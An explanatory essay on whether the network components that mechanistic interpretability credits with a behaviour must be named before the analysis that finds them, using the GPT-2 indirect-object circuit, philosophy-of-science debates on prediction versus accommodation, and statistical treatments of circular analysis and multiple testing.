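# Must the components credited with a neural network's behaviour be specified before the analysis that finds them?

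## How behaviour is credited to parts of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Many of its results are attributions, which are claims that some component of the network produces, or helps to produce, a given behaviour. A component can be anything from a single neuron to several dozen parts working together. These claims are causal. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate them, describes the component as one that "causally supports" the behaviour, which requires more than being active while the behaviour occurs.

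Researchers rarely know in advance which component of a network they will credit with a behaviour. They usually run experiments on the behaviour to find out which parts matter, then use the same experiments, or similar ones, as evidence for the attribution. Whether this is sound, or whether they must specify the component beforehand, depends on what the parts of a network are and how an experiment identifies one.

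### The parts

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input using those weights, so they vary with the input.

Most of the work discussed here concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Every layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez,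 Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the sum of the initial representation of the tokens and everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can alter one term and see how the output changes.

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture already defines them, but they may not be meaningful ones. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same of attention heads. Researchers are therefore interested in features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which means a fixed pattern across many neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and changing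 that activation should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Two common tools for finding features are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Its training does not specify which properties to look for.

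A circuit is a subgraph of the network that is supposed to produce some behaviour. The graph's nodes are attention heads and MLPs (or features), and its edges are the flow of information between them. Even a small model has very many candidate circuits. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges among them.

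### One attribution from start to finish

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how the model completes sentences about two people that stop just before a name. In one example, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the last words are "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

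To define the behaviour, Wang and colleagues first wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They also made corrupted versions of the prompts, with three unrelated names in place of the two, so that the sentences were still grammatical but had no right answer. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit (the raw score the network gives a candidate next token) minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

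Other metrics give different results. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses plain accuracy and gets 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The choice of metric also affects which components look important. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that switching from logits to probabilities can reverse their ranking.

Wang and colleagues next used ablation, an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Setting the component's output to zero is a crude way to do this, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the component's usual level of output. They therefore replaced a head's output with its average over the corrupted prompts, which keeps the information that a name belongs at this point in the sentence but removes the information about which name it is.

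Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. A researcher can copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour needs the component, or copy a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, respectively.

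According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a patching experiment has four ingredients: a clean input, a corrupted input, a metric, and a site at which to intervene. In the IOI study, the researchers chose the inputs and the metric, then searched for the site, having decided only that it would be an attention head. They did not search the MLPs, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.

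The researchers tested the heads one by one using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along a chosen route, in this case the direct route to the final scores. Patching most heads barely changed the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) reduced it sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

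The components first become known in this scan. Before it, a researcher could have guessed that some attention heads were moving the name to the end of the sentence, but could not have known that head 9.9 was one of them.

Wang and colleagues named the heads later still. They found that the three helpful heads attended mostly to the indirect object, and conjectured that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three "name mover heads" and repeated the procedure to find the heads that influence the name movers, then the heads that influence those. In total they found 26 heads in seven classes.

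| Class | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
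| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The researchers did not expect to find backup heads. To check that they had missed nothing, they ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then scanned the ablated network and found other heads doing the same job. They kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a selection they describe as arbitrary.

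Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. They kept their 26 heads, replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, and measured the logit difference again. It was 3.10, or 87% of the original 3.56.

That 87% depends partly on the circuit and partly on how it was measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations. Cutting individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. In the variant that best matches the original hypothesis, the median rose well above 100%, so the circuit alone separated the two names more widely than the full network does. Using activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered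 the score. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

Researchers also have no agreed standard for how faithful a circuit must be, and the threshold they choose heavily affects the circuit's size. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a conventionally fine-tuned model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on IOI and 16,000 to reach 95%.

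### Chosen by the test, then supported by it

The IOI study followed the usual order of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviewed several circuit studies and found a common workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the network. Then they patch repeatedly and discard the parts that the behaviour does not depend on. They identify the components only through this patching, and interpret their roles afterwards. If the result is unconvincing, they repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or division of the network "until they are satisfied with the explanation of the circuit components".

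Researchers included a head in the IOI circuit because interfering with it changed the logit difference on a certain family of prompts. The main evidence for the circuit is that it preserves the logit difference on the same family of prompts. This attribution is retrospective, meaning that the researchers picked out the credited components using the same analysis they offer as evidence for them. In a prospective attribution, researchers specify the components without using the results of that analysis.

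Automated methods select components by a criterion close to the one used to test the result. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ACDC, that works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose removal changes the network's predictions by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges tend to preserve the predictions because the algorithm selected them for that. Khadka goes further and trains a program to prune edges, rewarding it partly for faithfulness. He acknowledges that a circuit can then score highly as an artefact of the reward, so he adds other checks, including whether the circuit contains the heads that people had earlier found by hand. ACDC did well on a similar check. On a task that involves comparing years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 manually.

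Even the IOI study is not completely circular. The researchers patched heads in the scans to measure their separate effects, but tested faithfulness by running all 26 together with the other heads ablated. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that patching several components at once introduces interactions that no single-component score can measure, so the way the researchers picked the heads did not guarantee the 87% result.

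Wang and colleagues also tested their 26-head circuit for completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the two behave differently, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, nearly the size of the original effect. The faithfulness test had not revealed this. It also failed to distinguish the circuit from a cruder one of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads and scored about as well.

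It is reasonable to choose a component by testing candidates, unless almost any component would pass the test. Someone who tries every key on a ring until the door opens has found the right key, even if she could not have named it beforehand. But if the lock is so worn that almost any key will turn it, the open door is no evidence that she has found the right one, however carefully she tried them.

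Must a researcher specify a component before the analysis in order to credit it with a behaviour? If the specification comes only afterwards, could any result show it to be wrong?

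## What can be specified in advance

Before running an experiment, a researcher can fix the kind of component that counts as a candidate, the function or algorithm to look for, where in the network to look, and the test and the score needed to pass it. Someone who asks for prior specification could mean any of these, and most studies fix some and leave the rest open. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues fixed the kind of component and the metric, and left the location and the function open.

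### Four things to fix

Researchers nearly always specify the kind of component before the analysis, because a search needs a list of candidates. They disagree about what belongs on the list. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space or a node in a circuit, and each choice involves its own assumptions. The choice also limits what an analysis can find. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn that a circuit analysis restricted to attention heads will miss any step that the MLPs carry out.

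Specifying a component's function means stating what it represents or computes, which is more than naming the behaviour. "The network completes the sentence with the indirect object" describes a behaviour, while "this head copies whichever name it attends to" describes a function. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can find only concepts researchers were already looking for, because the training data need labels for the chosen property. Sometimes nobody would have thought to look for the right concept. Their review mentions a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) using a Fourier transform, which the researchers understood only in retrospect.

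Location is the hardest of the four to fix in advance, because a trained network's parts are unlabelled. A researcher can take a location from an earlier study or a separate dataset. Fixing the search method is a weaker commitment. Khadka trained his edge-pruning program on twelve behaviours, froze it, and applied it to behaviours that were not in its training set. He had settled the method before anyone chose the new behaviours, but nobody knew which edges it would keep.

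Researchers can fix the test and its pass mark before they know where the responsible components are. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, sets numerical thresholds "defined before analysis", so a claim that misses its threshold fails and cannot be quietly restated in a weaker form. The paper credits these thresholds with some of its most useful results, including the finding that attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, ranked components in roughly the wrong order near the end of training. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) applies the idea more loosely. Its AI agent must write down the result it expects before running a causal test of its hypothesis, but the instructions call for a description rather than a number, which leaves room to argue about borderline outcomes.

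### Prospective and retrospective attribution

An attribution is prospective for a result if the researchers specified the component without using that result. It is retrospective if they picked out the component through the analysis that produced the result. The same attribution can therefore be prospective for one result and retrospective for another.

For example, Wang and colleagues selected the name mover heads by the drop in logit difference, without using their copying scores. The attribution is therefore retrospective with respect to the drop but prospective with respect to the scores.

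These definitions do not mention dates. Philosophers of science have long debated whether dates matter, and in particular whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces how the idea of a "novel" prediction changed. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. Their view implausibly makes the strength of evidence depend on when somebody happened to learn a fact. Elie Zahar pointed to the peculiarities of Mercury's orbit, which were already known when Einstein developed general relativity. Einstein did not use them to construct the theory, so they could still count as novel evidence for it. Later writers called such evidence "use-novel".

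An attribution can be prospective with respect to results that already exist and retrospective with respect to results produced later. Suppose a laboratory runs patching experiments on two sets of prompts and stores the results in two files. A researcher opens the first file, picks a head, and only then opens the second. Her attribution is prospective with respect to the second set of results because she did not use them to pick the head. If she then publicly registers that head and repeats the first experiment on the same prompts, the attribution is still retrospective with respect to the new results, because a network with fixed weights will give essentially the same numbers again.

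One objection to use-novelty is that it makes evidence depend on what was in a scientist's mind. The philosopher John Worrall avoids this by asking whether the scientist *needed* the data to construct the hypothesis. This is often easier to establish in interpretability than in the history of physics, because the code for an automated search shows which data it used. Informal knowledge is harder to trace. Someone who predicts that head 9.9 matters after reading the IOI study has used the study's results, so they cannot cite those same results as confirming the prediction.

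Worrall also explains what evidence can support after it has been used to build a hypothesis. In his account, a theory often has a core that leaves some quantity open, and data fill in the value. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but an experimenter can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes support that wavelength only if there are independent grounds for the wave theory. The location of a component is open in much the same way. If there is already good reason to think that some head in GPT-2 small copies names, a scan can show which one it is. The scan gives much weaker support to the idea that any head copies names, since a scan always ranks some head highest.

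### Cases that are hard to classify

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide the field's methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they write down a candidate algorithm, then search the network for activations that correspond to its variables. The mapping from activations to variables is called the alignment map. To score it, they replace the activations aligned with one variable with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

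In what-then-where, researchers specify the algorithm first, but they choose its location because it scores well, often using an optimiser such as distributed alignment search. They then offer the same score as evidence that the algorithm is there, which makes the attribution retrospective with respect to that score. The choice of algorithm may also be partly retrospective. Méloux and colleagues observe that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and a team that tries several and reports the best has used the results to choose among them.

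| Case | Fixed without the results | Chosen from the results | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first, location searched for (what-then-where) | The algorithm | The location | Retrospective for the score that guided the search |
| Location first, interpretation later (where-then-what) | The behaviour and the kind of part | The location, then the function | Retrospective for the search; prospective for later experiments that influenced neither choice |
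| Head found on one prompt set, tested on another | The head, before the second test | Nothing from the second set | Prospective for the second set |
| Learned feature labelled from its top examples | The direction | The label | Retrospective for those examples; prospective for other text |

Learned features are an unusual case because they are identified in two steps. A sparse autoencoder finds a direction, and an annotator labels it after reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Davies and Khakzar call this interpreting a feature "retroactively". Their example is a feature in one of Anthropic's models that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it normally would not. The label was based on the top examples, so these altered answers are new evidence for it. However,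 the researchers extracted up to 34 million features, and confirming the label of one is little evidence of how many others have such a clear meaning.

A head or circuit tested on a second prompt set has clearly been specified in advance, but how much the test shows depends on how different the second set is. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter while keeping the task the same. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on prompts from related variants. They counted a failure only if the circuit performed worse than the one found for the tested variant by more than measurement noise.

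Of 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one and seven in neither. One task was to recall which object is in which box. A circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

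Such a failure does not necessarily refute the original attribution. The network may handle the first and eighth objects by different mechanisms, in which case the circuit is a correct account of the first. But researchers have to specify which prompts the claim covers when they specify the test. Otherwise, they could shrink the claim to fit any failure.

### Whether the algorithm has to come first

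Davies and Khakzar treat prior specification as a weakness of circuit research. They wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every circuit identified so far in a real language model (excluding toy models trained for interpretability studies) had "required pre-specifying a full algorithmic description". They argued that such a search can only work from the top down and will never find an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

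This claim was too strong even at the time. Wang and colleagues had a simple rule for the IOI task, but they could not have predicted the backup heads from it. The ACDC algorithm also doesn't require a description of how the network solves a task.

A clearer counterexample comes from Pythia 70M, a small general-purpose language model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues studied its ability to continue a numbered list, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They built a circuit out of sparse autoencoder features, and saw only after inspecting it that what looked like one behaviour came from two mechanisms. One promotes the next item in any ordered series, and the other copies elements of earlier lists in the same text. Mueller then traced the inputs to one of the features for ordered series and labelled them by hand, finding a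 progression that nobody had needed to specify beforehand. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the second detected sequences of numbers in any order, and those in the third detected increasing sequences.

AI agents now carry out parts of the same process. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 receives the components of a circuit and has to explain each one. It looks at experimental results, proposes three to five hypotheses, chooses further experiments, and repeats the cycle until it settles on an explanation, so each component's function is specified only at the end.

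Current methods still require researchers to define the task in advance. Rai and colleagues argue that the usual workflow also assumes, without testing, that one mechanism handles every example. The workflow averages each edge's importance over the whole dataset and returns a single circuit. To see what happens when the assumption is false, they mixed arithmetic problems and the box task in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two tasks apparently rely on different mechanisms. But the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, as well as or better than the specialised circuits did on their own tasks. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of those circuits.

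In this experiment, the researchers fixed an assumption before the search. It was wrong, but the result still passed the faithfulness test. Specifying something in advance exposes it to refutation only if the test could show it to be wrong. Rai and colleagues propose dropping the assumption by first grouping the examples by which edges matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, which moves another choice from before the analysis to after it.

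### Three charges against retrospective attribution

Critics of retrospective attribution often complain that it is too easy, because an analyst who searches long enough will always find something. This complaint can mean three different things.

Some candidate may meet the standard in nearly every network, whether or not the network works as claimed. For example, if the standard is "the head whose removal lowers the score most", every network with attention heads has one, including a network with random weights that cannot do the task. The same head could come first on every set of prompts, so the result need not be lucky or ambiguous, but it would still be no evidence of a mechanism.

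A second complaint is that several incompatible candidates can meet the standard in the same network. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of a behaviour incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. When they enumerated the possibilities in very small networks, they found many such explanations that fitted perfectly. This can happen even when the standard is not trivial to meet. A trained network might have two separate routes to the right answer, each sufficient alone, while a random network has none.

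The third is luck, since a candidate can pass on the inputs the researchers happened to use and fail on others. If GPT-2 small's 144 heads had nothing to do with some behaviour, and each had a 5% chance of passing a test anyway, about seven would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a hypothesis picked out of such data afterwards has not passed a severe test, because it would probably have turned up even if it were false.

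*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily chance findings can be confused with trivial ones. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised. Across 300 film reviews, some activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive. The authors do not expect these correlations to survive a standard correction for multiple tests, so chance is enough to explain them. They regard effects that are far larger than chance would produce, but no larger than in a randomised network, as a harder problem. Correcting for multiple tests will not remove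 these effects, because they are real, but they are trivial in the sense that a randomised network produces them too. The remedy is a null comparison, in which the same analysis is run on a network that lacks the claimed structure.

Naming a component before the analysis helps with some of these problems more than others. It largely removes the risk of finding a passing head by luck, because only one head is tested instead of 144. It does nothing about non-uniqueness, since a second head that nobody named may pass just as well. Its effect on triviality depends on why the standard is easy to meet. If one candidate in a thousand passes in any network, a head named in advance will probably fail unless there was a good reason to name it. If almost all candidates pass, naming one in advance makes no difference.

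### "Identifiable" means something else

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available observations can determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. "Identifiable in advance" therefore doesn't mean "specifiable in advance", though the two sound alike because identifying a component ordinarily means finding or naming it.

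*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expresses this formally. An interpretability task consists of a range of questions *q* about the network (such as what it would output if a certain activation changed), a set of admissible explanations *e*, and a measure *D* of how far apart two answers are. The error of an explanation is its average distance from the truth over those questions:

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*)

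The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers agreed beforehand to ignore. IIA fits this scheme because it equals 1 − *L*(*e*) when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong prediction counts as an error of one.

The definition does not depend on when anyone thought of *e*, so an explanation can be identifiable even if nobody could have specified it beforehand. Mayo's example of a well-tested hypothesis built from the data is the average test score of a class. Nobody can state the average before seeing the scores, yet the scores determine it exactly. Conversely, a researcher can specify a head in advance and see it pass every test, but the explanation is not identifiable if an incompatible one passes them all too.

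The paper proposes that researchers declare the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure in advance. This roughly specifies the kind of part and the test, but researchers still use the data to find the part's location. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. It acknowledges that someone could still choose a task that favours a preferred explanation, and its safeguard is that readers can see the choice.

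Economists use "identified" in a related sense, for a causal claim that follows from the data under stated assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to state such assumptions too. None of the ten well-known papers they examined, including the IOI study, had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers found no such section either, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is weak evidence about the full texts.

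Lin and Liu use activation patching as one example of their slogan "Validation is not identification". A large effect shows that the intervention changed the output. To conclude that the network normally uses the patched component, researchers must also assume that the patch did not activate some other pathway that is usually dormant. They could state that assumption, and plan a test of it, before they have any idea which component they will credit.

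## The argument for naming components first

The argument for requiring prior specification has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attribution earns credit only from evidence that could have gone against it.
2. A component that researchers chose because it passed a test could not have failed that test.
3. Therefore, only a component that researchers specified beforehand earns credit.

Both premises are partly right, but they do not support so strong a conclusion. Taken literally, it would mean that no head in the IOI circuit can be credited with the behaviour, because Wang and colleagues named none of them before they began patching. We would even have to disregard the name movers' copying scores, which played no part in selecting those heads.

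### Evidence that could have gone against the claim

The idea that evidence for an explanation should come from a test it could fail is familiar in interpretability. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as valid only if it makes testable predictions. They also separate how well an explanation fits the data its authors already had from how well it predicts new data, and compare this to the difference between a model's scores on its training and test sets.

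The risk is harder to define. Deborah Mayo's standard is that a false hypothesis would probably have failed the test, so data can support a hypothesis that scientists built from them. Her example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the 1919 eclipse, when two expeditions measured how far the sun bends starlight to check Einstein's prediction. One result from Brazil disagreed with the prediction, and the astronomers discarded it after concluding that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They devised this explanation to account for an awkward result, but Mayo argues that the evidence for it was good enough to meet her standard. A critic has replied that there were legitimate reasons to doubt the explanation.

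John Worrall's distinction between what a theory implies and what the data had to fill in can also separate rival theories. Seen from Earth, the planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This follows directly from Copernicus's idea that the Earth and the other planets orbit the sun, because they periodically pass one another. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, could reproduce the effect only by adding extra circles to the planets' paths and adjusting them to fit. So the backward motion gives unconditional support only to Copernicus's theory. A scan for the most influential head is like the Ptolemaic adjustment. A theory of the task would be like Copernicus's if it implied, before any scan, that the most influential head would attend to the indirect object.

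Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the danger to overfitting, which means fitting a theory to accidents of the data as well as to the real pattern. They suggest that building a theory to fit the data is a bad method only when it does not guard against this. One guard is a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

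score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Extra parameters let a model fit almost anything more closely, so the formula penalises each one. The formula does not apply directly to circuits, which usually assign no probability to the data. But a search over GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges decides whether to keep or discard each one, so it has many opportunities to overfit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a similar trade-off for explanations of networks. They take the logarithm of an explanation's accuracy, subtract its complexity, and call the explanation "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise the result.

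Hitchcock and Sober illustrate their view with two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If they propose the same theory, Penny's success gives no extra reason to believe it. Her success also adds nothing if the theories differ but a reader can calculate and compare their Akaike scores. It matters when the reader doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, because it suggests that Penny did not overfit.

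Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, groups this view with others as "weak predictivism", which treats a successful prediction as a sign of some other merit in the hypothesis. The value of naming components first would then depend on how much of the search a reader can inspect. Registering them in advance would add little to an automated search with published code, but much more to a search in which a team kept adjusting its prompts by hand.

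Almost nobody still defends the view that *only* predicted data can support a hypothesis. Dellsén shows that it gives bad results for ordinary revisions, and his example carries over easily to networks. Suppose a researcher credits a behaviour to one head, and her account passes ten tests. An eleventh experiment reveals that a second head also contributes, so she adds it to her account. On this view, none of the eleven results would support the new account, because she designed it to fit them. Her old account, which she now knows is incomplete, would keep the support of the first ten.

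### Choosing the component that passed

The premise that a chosen component could not have failed closely resembles an argument by the philosopher Ronald Giere. He wrote in 1984 that facts used to build a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting" it, and so provide no evidence that it is true.

Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn that holds an unknown mix of black and white tickets. Someone draws a ticket and puts it back many times, and finds that 30% of the draws are black. She then proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws strongly support this hypothesis, even though she built it from them. According to Howson, Giere confused the experiment with its outcome. The outcome fits the hypothesis, but the experiment could have had a different outcome.

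Mayo finds an ambiguity in the claim that a hypothesis built from data will fit "no matter what". Such a hypothesis will fit whatever the data turn out to be, but it doesn't follow that it would fit whether or not it is true. In her class average example, described earlier, any set of scores would have produced an average that fits them, but a false average would not have fitted the actual scores.

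The same distinction applies to an attention head. Suppose a scan ranks head 9.9 first. It was certain beforehand that some head would come first and that the researcher would pick it, but not that it would be head 9.9. If patching head 9.9 had made no difference to the output, the scan would very probably have shown that. The scan is therefore good evidence that head 9.9 affects the logit difference on these prompts, which is a measurement much like Howson's 30%. It is weaker evidence about the head's effect on other prompts, and weaker still about what the head does.

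Selection is risky when noise can be mistaken for an effect. The standard demonstration comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), examine "double dipping", using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They work with scans that divide the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 100,000. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in one region, the inferior temporal cortex, revealed the kind of object and the kind of judgement.

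One brain-imaging analysis first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in at least one pair of conditions. It then split the data in half and tried to identify the conditions in one half from the patterns in the other. It identified both the object category and the task more than 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. The split came too late, because the selection had already favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the two halves.

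Once they selected voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the circular analysis had produced a false finding. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that finding was true but exaggerated.

Selection can also distort how researchers describe a component they have located correctly. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a proper statistical correction, and found the right place. But the voxels selected at its edge tended to be those where noise had raised the response in A. When they used the same data to compare A with B, they found a significant difference, at the usual 5% level, in 20 of 100 simulations, although the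 true difference was zero. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by finding a genuine name mover on one set of prompts, then using the same prompts to compare its effect on two types of sentence.

A comparison can be circular even if nobody is trying to pick the best candidate. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons recorded before and after some manipulation, with no overall change. When the researchers group the neurons by their activity in the first recording, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Some of those neurons were quiet in the first recording only by chance, so their activity would have tended to rise even without the manipulation.

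Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They do not infer that the papers' main conclusions were wrong, since those conclusions may not depend on the distorted results and many of the distortions may be small.

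Naming a component beforehand does not prevent every kind of circularity. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) examines analyses that present existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. A researcher could name a brain region in advance and still make this error. Rubinov recommends testing a proposed discovery against a benchmark model that already contains the known facts.

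### How many useless heads would pass

A network's results are repeatable, unlike those of a brain scan, so the noise in interpretability comes mainly from the choice of prompts. An attention head may look important because of the names and objects that happened to appear in the sampled prompts.

In the earlier example of 144 useless heads, each with a 5% chance of passing the test on a random sample of prompts, the expected number that pass is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

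1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.9994

or more than 99.9%. A researcher who names one head first and tests only that one has a 5% chance of crediting a useless head. This is the best argument for naming components first, and it doesn't rely on Giere's mistake. Any given head could have failed, but the researcher's search was almost bound to succeed.

The figure of 99.9% depends on the tests being independent, though the figure of 7.2 does not. Heads in the same network often respond to the same features of a prompt, so useless heads would tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that none passes would be higher.

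The example also assumes that useless heads have no effect. In a real network, most heads probably have some slight effect on the output, and with enough prompts a statistical test would detect it. Such a head isn't a false positive, but its effect is too small to credit it with the behaviour. With 100,000 prompts, chance is a minor problem, and it is harder to decide how large an effect must be for a head to count.

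Selection also does the least damage when one candidate clearly stands out. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated an analyst who picks the candidate with the highest measured score and calculates an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true score. When no candidate was better than the others, the interval contained the true score less than 1% of the time. This rose to 78% when the difference between candidates was moderate and 89% when it was strong, close to the intended 90%. A strong candidate wins in nearly every sample, so its win depends little on the noise in any one of them. The three name movers stood out from most other heads in this way. The eight backup heads, which the researchers selected using a 2% cut-off, are more exposed to the problem.

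### Correcting for the search

Statisticians have several ways to allow for a search, and none requires naming the component in advance. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 144 heads and a permitted error rate of 5%, each head would have to pass at a level of 0.05 / 144, or about 0.035%. The chance that at least one useless head passes is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

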